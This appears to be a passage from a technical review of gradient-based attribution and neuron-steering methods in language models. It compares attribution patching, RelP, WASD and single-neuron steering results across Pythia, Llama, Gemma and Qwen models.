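In June 2026, Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact effects in five model families, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They split the error into two parts:

exact effect − estimate = ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first part is quadratic in δ and, for a single neuron, is the curvature term ½βt² from the previous section. The correction adds this part to the estimate, leaving only the cubic remainder as error.

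Their results for Pythia models show how much the error depends on the component. The figures are medians over components and prompts.

| Component | Model | Error of attribution patching | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream at one layer | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
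| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The two sets of neuron rows describe the same intervention and differ only in where the linear approximation starts. If it starts before the activation function, it has to approximate that function too, and the median error in Pythia-2.8B is 35.4 per cent. Starting after the function reduces the error to 6.2 per cent, with no correction or extra computation.

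Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how later layers respond and little to the local non-linearity of the patched component. But the table suggests that for neurons scored before the activation function, this function causes most of the error.

A correction based on the curvature of the activation function f, ½f″(z)δ², greatly increased the error, to more than 750 per cent. This has been cited as evidence that the activation function is unimportant. But the correction omits the gradient of the metric with respect to the neuron's output, which the chain rule multiplies by f″(z). Without that gradient, the correction is on the wrong scale, so its failure doesn't establish that conclusion.

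The median error for attention heads is small, but errors are much larger among the heads that matter most. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, Zhang and Wang measured an error of between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of exact effects, depending on the model and task. The second-order correction usually reduced this error, for example from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on indirect object identification.

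For Pythia-410M on the same task, the correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. The change in activation was so large that the cubic remainder dominated. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting at each one reduced the error to 18 per cent.

Such an error can change a head's ranking. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest exact effect on indirect object identification, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, outside a shortlist of 20. The corrected estimate of 0.404 was about half the true effect but enough to rank the head 12th. The correction hardly changed Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of heads and was 0.568 before and 0.567 after.

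Zhang and Wang suggest using the reliability score, the ratio of the curvature term to the first-order estimate, to decide which components to correct. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

The cost is reasonable for a few hundred attention heads but not for neurons. Each correction takes one forward and two backward passes, about three times the computation of a backward pass. Zhang and Wang describe obtaining all the corrections at once from a single product of H with the changes in every component. But the entry for component i in that product is

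δᵢHᵢ₁δ₁ + δᵢHᵢ₂δ₂ + δᵢHᵢ₃δ₃ + …

Only the Hᵢᵢ term contributes to the effect of patching component i alone. The other terms are interactions between components, and they can be much larger. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined size of a typical attention head's interactions with the other heads was 77 times the head's own curvature. An accurate correction therefore has to be calculated separately for each component.

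For a single neuron, measuring the effect exactly is faster than correcting the estimate. In Qwen3-8B, one second-order product took about as long as 15 exact patches. In Gemma-2-9B, correcting the estimates for 256 neurons took about 19 seconds per layer, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 53 to 125 seconds.

### Errors that many components share

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used exact patches to learn about the gradient's errors on components they had not patched. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. The gradient also tended to overestimate the same components on different sets of prompts. If the same were true of neurons in larger models, exactly patching a handful of them would remove most of the error.

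Their results for Gemma-2-9B show a different pattern. They patched every neuron in three of the model's 42 layers and calculated each layer's total absolute error as a percentage of its total absolute effect. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual completion and subject-verb agreement.

| Task | Attribution patching alone | Highest estimates replaced by exact effects | With the shared correction as well |
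|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1.47% | 1.29% | 0.95% |
| Factual completion | 1.83% | 1.73% | 1.23% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.40% | 0.91% | 0.72% |

The initial errors are very small. Replacing the highest estimates with exact effects removed only 6 per cent of the error on factual completion and 12 per cent on indirect object identification, so most of the error was in neurons with lower estimates. To reduce the error on factual completion to 0.5 per cent, a researcher would have to patch 9,904 of the 14,336 neurons, working from the highest estimate down.

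The shared correction relies on many of the errors having the same sign. With a budget of 256 exact patches per layer, Zhang and colleagues divide the neurons into eight groups by the size of their estimates and patch eight neurons from each. They take the median error of these 64 neurons and add it to the estimate of every neuron they do not patch. They use the other 192 patches on the neurons with the highest estimates.

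This reduced the average error per neuron by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B, compared with spending the same time on exact patches alone. But when the sample used to calculate the median consisted of the neurons with the highest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine tests, because those neurons were not typical of the rest.

Learning a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52 per cent for one of those models on indirect object identification. The heads had been measured mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not representative.

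### Which errors change the top of the ranking

If every estimate of a neuron's effect is within 5 per cent of the exact value, two neurons can swap places in the ranking only if their effects differ by less than about 11 per cent. Errors of that size are typical when neurons are scored after the activation function. They would reorder neurons with similar effects but would not remove an important neuron from a shortlist of several hundred. Scoring neurons before the activation function can noticeably change the top of the list, because errors of up to 35 per cent can swap neurons whose effects differ by a factor of two.

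Errors that all neurons share have little effect on how the neurons rank. Doubling every estimate changes no ranks. Adding the same number to every estimate preserves the order from most negative to most positive, although it can change a ranking by absolute value when positive and negative effects are close in size. The shared correction of Zhang and colleagues makes the scores more accurate but doesn't help find missed neurons, because a neuron with an estimate near zero and a large true effect receives the same small adjustment as thousands of unimportant ones.

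Attribution patching can have a low average error and still miss a very influential neuron. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, an error of 1.47 per cent of the summed effects is 211 times the effect of an average neuron. All of that error could in principle come from one neuron whose large effect was estimated as zero.

Better evidence comes from checking how many of the most important neurons the ranking identifies. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect recall of the ten neurons with the largest exact effects in each Gemma-2-9B layer tested, with or without the shared correction. Both procedures patch the neurons with the highest estimates, so the gradient ranking must have almost always placed the true top ten among the first few hundred before any correction. The result covers only three layers and three simple language tasks, and it does not show how well the ranking identifies the next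 hundred most important neurons.

A method can lower the average error yet find fewer of the top-ranked components. In one test on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B, a method for choosing which heads to patch reduced the average error by 11 per cent, but recall of the top ten heads fell from 99.2 to 97.0 per cent.

Cancellation is the only error that these studies showed pushing important neurons far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues found it in a few neurons on a single pair of prompts, and averaging over prompts made it less of a problem. For patches between two ordinary prompts, the gradient therefore usually ranks the most important neurons near the top if researchers score them after the activation function. A researcher studying a single prompt has more reason to use GradDrop or to patch random subsets of the neurons that the gradient ranked low.

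## What happens when gradient-chosen neurons are changed

A ranking can be accurate for single neurons and still produce a poor set, because the joint effect of several neurons can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers therefore also test the highest-ranked neurons as a group, by ablating, swapping or steering them together and measuring how the behaviour changes. In three studies from 2026, changing small groups of neurons chosen with the help of attribution scores had large effects on a model's grammar, its answers to factual questions and the language it wrote in.

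### Choosing between "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues tested gradient-chosen neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". The contrasting prompt replaces "secretaries" with "secretary". They measured behaviour as the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of prompts to choose neurons and another 40 to test them.

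They scored each neuron separately at each token and kept those with the highest scores. To test the chosen set, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with averages. Faithfulness is the share of the metric that survives:

faithfulness = (M with only the chosen neurons intact − M₀) / (M of the full model − M₀)

Here M₀ is the metric when every neuron is set to its average activation. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but sets only the chosen neurons to their averages and leaves the rest intact. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the metric is 4.0 in the full model and M₀ is 0.5. If the metric is 3.8 with only the chosen neurons intact and 0.7 with only the others intact, faithfulness is 0.94 and completeness is 0.06.

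With a scoring method called RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect values of both. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token, so the chosen set is about 0.007 per cent of the roughly 2.75 million combinations of neuron and token in a six-token prompt. The set is not a complete mechanism, because the attention heads worked normally throughout the test.

Many of the chosen neurons have an understandable role. Those at the subject and the preposition after it are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. Those at the last token are in the final layers and respond to whether the verb is singular or plural. One middle-layer neuron activates on plural nouns in several languages.

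Integrated gradients also found sets of neurons that worked, but they had to be larger than the sets RelP found with only one backward pass to get the same result. RelP still did better when Arora and colleagues scored the neurons without contrasting prompts, using each neuron's activation instead of the difference between two activations.

### A gradient with the non-linear steps frozen

RelP, short for relevance patching, runs the model normally on a prompt but changes the backward pass. In the backward pass, each non-linear step is treated as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on that prompt.

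Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number, which RelP holds fixed. RelP also holds the attention weights fixed, so the gradient passes through attention only via the information each head copies from other tokens. Llama's activation function is f(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) fixed, so the slope of f becomes σ(x).

Since σ(x) equals f(x)/x, this slope is the average slope of the function between 0 and x. DeepLIFT would use the same ratio at this step if its reference value were zero. At x = −1.28, the true slope is nearly zero but σ(x) is 0.22. An earlier neuron that affects the output through this point would get almost no credit from an ordinary gradient but some from RelP.

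Llama's feed-forward blocks also multiply two quantities to produce each activation, which would cause the product to be counted twice. If the quantities are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication so that the contributions add up to 6.

RelP freezes attention weights, which avoids the misleading gradients of saturated heads but creates another kind of false negative. If a neuron affects the answer only by changing which tokens a later head attends to, RelP gives it a score of zero, however large its effect.

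RelP is therefore the gradient of a simplified model, so its success is only indirect evidence for ordinary gradients. Integrated gradients uses the original model's gradients, so its results are more direct evidence. Arora and colleagues tested the sets of neurons chosen by each method on the original model.

### Steering one step of an answer

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could answer by first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers wanted to find neurons for each step.

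The researchers kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5 per cent of the behaviour metric, which was the sum of the five highest logits. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed. The researchers then hand-picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Four groups represent Texas, Dallas, the concept of a state and the concept of a capital. Of the other two, one promotes naming a capital and the other promotes saying "Austin".

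Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and the new answers fitted the groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the group for the concept of a state did not change the top answer.

They also steered a single neuron, the one with the highest score in the group that promotes naming a capital, by multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

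This is good evidence that a gradient ranking can contain neurons that control a particular step. It is weaker evidence that the ranking itself identified them, because people chose 23 of the 257 neurons by reading descriptions. Arora and colleagues do not report steering random groups of the same size with the same range of multipliers, so it is unclear how often such a group would also change the answer. They measured next-token probabilities, which do not show whether longer text would stay coherent.

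The experiment multiplied existing activations, so it could not have found a neuron that is inactive on these questions but would change the answer if a researcher activated it.

Neurons with no special role in a task can also score highly. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every dataset and at many tokens. In another experiment, where the model had to infer a user's gender, six of these 12 had average scores between 6 and 14 per cent, as high as the best task-specific neurons. The metric probably contributed, because it was the sum of the top five logits, which, unlike a logit difference, rises when a neuron raises all the logits.

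For addition, they checked whether the scores depended on the last digit of the sum, using all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. The best neuron for sums ending in 8, such as 21 + 17, scored higher on those sums than on sums with a different last digit in 94.5 per cent of comparisons. They found a similarly selective neuron for each of the other nine digits. This pattern in the attributions makes the scores easier to interpret, but it does not show whether the neurons control the model's answers.

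### Comparing methods on a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers compare attribution methods on the same models and tasks. Its circuit localisation track tests how well methods find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour. Mueller and colleagues reported that the best methods on this track were attribution and mask optimisation, which uses training to learn which components to keep.

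The scoring does not depend on a single cut-off. A method ranks the connections between components, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the ranking. In each circuit, it replaces the activations carried by the excluded connections with activations from a contrasting prompt and calculates faithfulness, F. If k is the proportion of connections in the circuit, the two scores are

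CPR = average of F as k goes from 0 to 1

CMD = average of |1 − F| as k goes from 0 to 1

CPR is higher for circuits that produce the behaviour strongly, including those that exaggerate it. CMD measures how far a circuit departs from the full model in either direction, so lower is better. If F is 0.5 when k is below 0.1 and 1 otherwise, CMD is 0.05. If F is 1.2 at every circuit size, CPR is 1.2, which looks excellent, but CMD is 0.2.

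Arora and colleagues later tested RelP on the benchmark with Llama 3.1 and compared its scores with those published for other methods. The values below are CMD scores.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
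| Same, with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

All the attribution methods in the table beat a random ranking. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, but its average matches that of ordinary attribution patching, and two of its three first places are ties. The RelP results they report are also from the best-performing of several variants. The benchmark does not clearly show the advantage RelP had over other gradients in their neuron experiments.

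The difference between ranking connections and ranking whole components is much larger. One likely reason is that keeping a component means keeping all its connections, so a circuit of a given size can include fewer components. The components here are attention heads and entire feed-forward blocks, so a ranking of 12 or 32 blocks is weak evidence of whether gradients can find the right few neurons among the thousands inside each block.

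### A grammar circuit with 18 neurons

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied agreement in smaller models that have many training checkpoints available. Their main model was Pythia-1b, which has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each. They found the neurons using 400 pairs of prompts, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and tested them on 192 pairs.

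Their metric, the agreement gap, is the log probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. They applied RelP to this metric, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient in the simplified model and averaging over prompts. They treated the scores as hypotheses and tested the neurons with two interventions:

necessity = (G − G with the set averaged) / G

sufficiency = (G − G with the set swapped) / (G − G′)

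G is the agreement gap on the original prompts. G′ is the gap on the contrasting prompts, measured with the same two verb forms, so it is negative when the model is right. The swap applies activation patching to the whole set of neurons at once. A sufficiency of 100 per cent means swapping the set has as much effect as changing the sentence's subject.

The simplest test of the ranking used only neurons at the subject token. Yao and colleagues added neurons in order of RelP score until both necessity and sufficiency reached 50 per cent. This took about 31 of the token's 131,072 neurons in the fully trained Pythia-1b, and between 6 and 58 neurons in eight versions of the smaller Pythia-410m that differ only in their random starting point and training order. Two further versions, which had setbacks during training, took 30 and 255.

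At training step 2,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1b already chose the right verb in nearly all cases, but the same test required about 555 neurons to reach 50 per cent. Yao and colleagues conclude that the mechanism becomes more concentrated as training continues. However, each count is only an upper limit on the smallest set that would work, because a better ranking might reach 50 per cent with fewer neurons.

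They then built a small circuit by hand for the final version of Pythia-1b. It has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head that carries the information forward, and eight neurons at the last token. Averaging this circuit reduced the agreement gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78 per cent. Swapping it changed the gap to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83 per cent.

| Set | Necessity | Sufficiency |
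|---|---|---|
| Attention head alone | 67% | 68% |
| Head and 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| Head and all neurons in the same layers and positions | 83% | 88% |

The 18 neurons do nearly as well as the roughly 115,000 in the last row, but the head alone produces most of the effect. Yao and colleagues found the head by direct intervention rather than with a gradient. The neurons add 11 points of necessity and 15 of sufficiency. These figures understate the role of the neurons at the subject, because much of their effect passes through the head and is already counted in the first row.

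The circuit also worked on sentences that Yao and colleagues had not used to find it. On 80 examples from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73 per cent and its sufficiency 82 per cent. With new verbs, sufficiency was 85 per cent, but it fell to 42 per cent when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", probably because the neurons at the last token respond to the end of a noun phrase.

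The ten neurons at the subject show why the choice of prompts matters. All are active on plural nouns and nearly inactive on singular ones. One has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and −0.10 on singular ones. On singular sentences alone, its activation times gradient would be about 33 times smaller than a score based on the difference between the two activations. Yao and colleagues used equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, and both kinds of score gave the same top 50.

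### Agreement between gradient methods

Yao and colleagues also computed integrated gradients with eight steps to check that RelP's simplifications had not distorted the ranking. The two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in Pythia-1b, and all 18 neurons in the circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings.

Two versions of RelP agreed much less further down their rankings of neurons. One blocks the gradient through other feed-forward blocks, so it leaves out the effect a neuron has through other neurons that process its output. The other includes those paths. The two versions shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. The neurons at the very top seem easy to identify, but the rest of the ranking depends heavily on the details of the method.

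The agreement on 44 neurons makes it unlikely that RelP's simplifications determined which neurons ranked highest. The methods could still share false negatives. For example, a neuron that is inactive on both prompts scores zero under either method. A circuit built from highly ranked neurons cannot reveal those that both methods rank low.

Yao and colleagues took candidate neurons for the circuit from both RelP and a supervised method, which finds the direction in the residual stream that represents singular or plural and then looks for neurons that write along it. They started with 21 neurons and removed three that made little difference. All 18 remaining neurons ranked highly under RelP, so the supervised method did not add any important neuron that RelP had missed. This is a useful check, but it involved only a few extra neurons.

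### Searching for a set that works

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, argue that a high attribution score guarantees neither that a component is necessary nor that it is sufficient. Their method searches for a small set of components sufficient to keep the model's next token the same when the prompt changes. They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with 1,820 sentiment-classification sentences and 2,191 factual prompts.

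The search starts from the scores of Circuit Tracer, an attribution tool from Anthropic. Circuit Tracer replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to imitate them, then traces contributions between the units of those components. Yu and colleagues appear to use "neurons" to mean these units, not the neurons of the original model, so their results are only indirect evidence about neuron rankings.

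For each prompt, WASD creates altered versions by deleting or replacing parts of it, and records the activation and contribution of every unit. It then tests the units one at a time, starting with the highest average contribution. It holds each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, and keeps it in the set only if the model then gives the original answer on more of the altered prompts. The search stops when the model gives the original answer at least 90 per cent of the time. A final step removes any unnecessary units from the set.

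The comparison used the top three, five or ten units in Circuit Tracer's own ranking, also held at amplified values. Precision is the share of altered prompts on which the model kept its answer.

| Set | Precision, sentiment | Precision, facts |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer, top 3 | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Circuit Tracer, top 5 | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| Circuit Tracer, top 10 | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| WASD (average of 1.5 units for sentiment, 2.8 for facts) | 91.9% | 92.6% |

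This is not a fair test of attribution against another way of choosing units. WASD measures precision after each addition and stops only when precision passes 90 per cent, so scores just above 90 per cent are almost guaranteed. Yu and colleagues do not describe keeping a separate set of alterations for the final test. For the baseline, they tuned one multiplier for each set size to give the best average precision, but kept the choice of units fixed.

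WASD also depends on the ranking that Yu and colleagues claim it beats, since it tries the units with the highest attribution scores first. The results therefore support using attribution to find candidates and interventions to choose among them, much as Nanda proposed. To test whether the attribution scores helped, Yu and colleagues could have run the same search with the units in random order or ranked another way.

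The search discards any unit that does not improve precision when added, so it can miss two units that work only as a pair. It also holds units at 6.5 times their highest recorded activation, so a successful set may not be one the model normally relies on.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the model complete English prompts in Chinese. They searched for units using a few Chinese prompts, and used another language model to judge whether the output was Chinese. The model responded in Chinese in 89.4 per cent of completions with WASD's units, compared with 60.4 per cent with prompting and 14.8 per cent with the top five units from Circuit Tracer.

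The baseline was at a further disadvantage here because it had a different target. Circuit Tracer ranks units by their contribution to one next token. If a Chinese prompt asks for the capital of the country that contains Shanghai, that token would be part of the answer, and the important units might concern China or capital cities. WASD searched directly for units that make the output Chinese. A fairer baseline would rank units by their contribution to a metric that compares the logits of Chinese and English tokens.

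The quality of the Chinese text is also uncertain. Its average perplexity was 251, which means that another language model predicting the text was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 251 equally likely tokens at each step. The confidence interval overlaps with that of Circuit Tracer, whose average was 332. It is therefore unclear whether the units meet the condition that text should stay coherent under steering. Arora and colleagues studied output language in Llama with prompts in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons whose attribution scores depended on the language, but no single neuron that controlled it.

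### What a successful intervention proves

If changing a chosen set of neurons changes the behaviour in the expected way, the set can control the behaviour under that intervention. This result alone doesn't show whether the ranking missed other neurons that control it, but some of these experiments provide evidence about this.

When faithfulness is close to 1, the model can produce the behaviour without the normal activations of the other neurons. When completeness is close to 0, those other neurons cannot produce the behaviour by themselves. The roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues selected met both conditions.

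To test the neurons outside their circuit more directly, Yao and colleagues left the circuit untouched and replaced the activations of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with activations from random sentences. The agreement gap was 3.68 when the subjects of those sentences had the same grammatical number as the original subject and 3.54 when they had the opposite number. If the other neurons had a large combined influence on agreement, the second figure would have been much lower.

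But a small combined effect can hide large individual ones. Suppose the ranking missed one neuron that raises the metric by 2 and another that lowers it by 2. Averaging both would leave the metric unchanged, yet steering either alone could control the behaviour. Pythia-1b contains neurons that have opposing effects. Five of the eight neurons at the last token in the circuit favour the wrong verb form, and averaging all five increased the agreement gap by 24.7 per cent.

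These tests also cannot reveal neurons whose activations hardly vary between the prompts, even if steering them would have a large effect.

A successful test also doesn't show that the set is the best of its size. In the final version of Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues compared the top 16 neurons from their two versions of RelP. They measured the improvement from adding each set to the attention heads as a percentage of the improvement from adding 1,024 neurons. The set from the version they used to build the circuit achieved 51.7 per cent in necessity and 64.6 per cent in sufficiency, and the other set achieved 54.9 and 66.3 per cent. Both sets work, but a set from an entirely different kind of ranking might work better. To find out, researchers would need to intervene on neurons that the gradient ranked low, at the strengths they would use for steering.

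## Single neurons that steer behaviour despite small gradients

The best evidence that neurons with small gradients can control behaviour comes from Liu's *Leverage Is Not Reach*, a single-author preprint from the security company Palo Alto Networks. Liu steered individual neurons in several open models and describes two harmless cases in which the neuron ranked near the bottom by gradient. Steering one neuron switches a model's answers from English to Chinese, and steering the other makes a model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. Liu also gives two reasons why gradients fail to identify such neurons, but these are less convincing than the experiments.

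### Dose, trigger and ceiling

Liu steers a neuron by adding tv to the residual stream at one layer, and calls t the dose. The effect on later layers depends on how closely the new residual stream aligns with v. This alignment is the cosine introduced earlier, s / √(1 + s²), where s is the length of tv divided by the length of the original residual stream.

The original content of the residual stream shrinks at the same time, because normalisation divides it by √(1 + s²).

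| Length of the added vector, s | Alignment with v | Original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 96% |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 71% |
| 1.55 | 0.84 | 54% |

The measured alignments in six models matched the formula to two decimal places, mostly because two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

The framework adds two thresholds. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour changes, and the ceiling is the alignment at which the text collapses into repetition or nonsense. A neuron is a controller if its trigger is below its ceiling.

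A trigger of 0.3 corresponds to s = 0.3 / √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.31. To reach it, one neuron must add a vector 31 per cent as long as the residual stream, which already contains the output of every earlier layer. On ordinary text, the alignment is usually near zero. If a neuron's normal output were 1 per cent as long as the residual stream, it would need about 31 times its normal activation to reach the trigger.

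To find the steering strength s at which text collapses, Liu steered 24 random neurons in each of eight models. The average s was between 1.37 and 1.79 in seven models, an alignment of 0.81 to 0.87, but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. Most pushes strong enough to change a behaviour in the other models would therefore ruin Gemma's text. Liu attributes Gemma's low threshold to its residual stream, whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension.

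Gemma-3-4B also normalises the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. None of the four neurons Liu tested in this model could reach an alignment above 0.19 through its own activation, however strong. In the Llama and Qwen models, setting the activation is equivalent to adding tv directly to the residual stream.

Liu acknowledges that the rule is close to a definition, because "coherent control" already means that the behaviour changes before the text collapses. It becomes a testable theory only if the thresholds can be predicted. On 15 new neurons, the predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average. Liu correctly predicted whether a neuron was a controller in 11 cases, but labelling every neuron a controller would have been right in 10. Liu cannot yet predict triggers from a model's weights. The framework is therefore more useful for choosing and reporting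 doses than for predicting which neurons will control behaviour.

### Switching to Chinese and to multiplication

Liu looked for candidate neurons by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, then steered them to see which changed the behaviour. Steering the language neuron in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B makes the model answer "What is a computer?" in fluent Chinese. When the arithmetic neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is steered, the model responds to "3+4=" with "3×4=12". Liu scores this result by checking for the exact product.

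| | Language neuron | Arithmetic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by gradient | Bottom few per cent | Last of 61 (α = −0.08) |
| Trigger | About 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Ceiling | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Token at which the change appears | First | Eighth |
| Random neurons with the same effect | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The language neuron switched the model's answers to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. The arithmetic neuron still made the model multiply after a series of worked additions.

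The random neurons came from the same layer as each controller and had write directions of similar length. Steering them did not stop the model from writing fluent English or adding correctly, so a push of this size is not enough to cause the switch. None of the ten random neurons was a controller, but ten are too few to show how rare controllers are, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for their share of the layer still reaches 28 per cent.

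Both neurons steer behaviour only when the push is opposite to the write direction. This corresponds to a large negative activation, which is possible in these models because each activation is the product of two quantities.

Close to the ceiling, the language neuron still produces Chinese characters, but the text becomes repetitive. A test that only checks the language would pass this text, so Liu also measures how varied it is. The usual measure, the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, is always 1 for Chinese because it relies on spaces between words. Liu instead uses the share of distinct characters, which detects repetition but would not detect fluent text that ignored the question.

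After Liu stopped steering partway through an answer, the model kept writing Chinese in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, apparently because of the text it had already written. Without any steering, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when the answer began in Chinese, and on none when it began in English. The neuron may therefore only need to change the first few tokens. Multiplication persisted after steering stopped in only 8 to 33 per cent of cases.

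### Behaviours without a known controller

Liu also looked for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that would make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. None of the 1,200 neurons tested in eight layers did so. Those layers contain 114,688 neurons, so if exactly one had this effect, a random sample of 1,200 would have had about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

A second search covered all 57,344 neurons in four layers. It scored each neuron by how much pushing it raised the logit of an opening bracket relative to other tokens, then generated text while pushing each of the top 24 per layer. Many of these neurons strongly promoted the bracket, but the best produced valid JSON on only one of four prompts. The model produced JSON on all six prompts that requested it. A neuron can therefore strongly affect the first token without producing the behaviour that usually follows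 it.

The search for a neuron that reverses sorting order also failed. The best of 1,200 candidates made the model sort two of 12 lists in descending order, and both lists began with their largest number. Many unrelated neurons had the same effect on those two lists. On other lists, steering mostly scrambled the order.

Most independent work on language switching has used groups of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports controlling the output language by adding to the activations of many language-specific neurons, but notes that text quality needs more study. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), an established set of 61 neurons switched output to English almost perfectly. For other target languages, only a set of neurons chosen for their negative activations worked. This is consistent with Liu's neuron, which switches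 the model away from English when its activation is strongly negative.

The result may be specific to certain models. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) steered with a residual-stream direction that represents language rather than one neuron's write direction. This switched English to Chinese on 99.1 per cent of 580 prompts in three models but failed in the other 16 they tested.

### Do long write directions explain the ranking?

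Liu's first explanation is that gradient rankings favour neurons that make the text collapse. Neurons with long write directions tend to have large gradients, as shown earlier, and they also reach the ceiling at a smaller dose.

This is true only if every neuron receives the same dose. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the text collapses at s = 1.5. Neuron C's write direction has length 2 and neuron D's has length 0.5. At a dose of t = 100, s is 2 for neuron C, which is above the collapse point, and 0.5 for neuron D, which may be enough to control the behaviour. But if the researcher chooses each dose to give s = 0.5, both neurons are equally far from collapse.

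Liu recommends choosing doses this way. In the experiments with random neurons, the value of s at which text collapsed was only weakly related to the length of the write direction (average absolute correlation 0.26). A long write direction therefore doesn't make coherent control much harder when the dose is calibrated.

Dividing each neuron's gradient by |v| would stop the score from favouring neurons with long write directions. The score would then estimate the effect per unit of length added to the residual stream, which is closer to what calibrated steering measures. Liu does not report a ranking by this score.

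The length of a controller's write direction is also unlikely to explain why it would rank near the bottom. Halving that length halves the gradient, which would not bring a large gradient close to zero.

### Writing off the readout direction

The second explanation is meant to account for the missed controllers. Liu argues that these neurons write at right angles to the readout direction, the direction in the residual stream along which the behaviour metric increases when the model computes its logits. Their output would then have no immediate effect on the metric, but later layers would convert it into a change in behaviour. Liu infers that the gradient must be near zero.

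The inference does not follow, because a full gradient also includes the indirect paths described earlier. If u is the readout direction, and the final normalisation is left out for simplicity,

α = u·v + (effect of v on the metric through later layers)

Suppose u·v is zero, but each unit of the neuron's output raises a later neuron's activation by 0.5, and each unit of that activation raises the metric by 2. The gradient is then 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. It would be zero only if the later layers did not respond to a small change in the neuron's output, or if the effects of their responses on the metric cancelled out.

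Liu defines α using the gradient with respect to the residual stream at the neuron's own layer, which includes these later effects. Direct logit attribution, a different method, uses only u·v and would miss the neuron.

It is also normal for a neuron's output direction to be almost orthogonal to the readout direction. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. For refusal, Liu reports that controllers' cosines with the readout direction fall within the range for random pairs. Near-orthogonality can't explain why controllers would rank below most other neurons, because almost all of those neurons share it.

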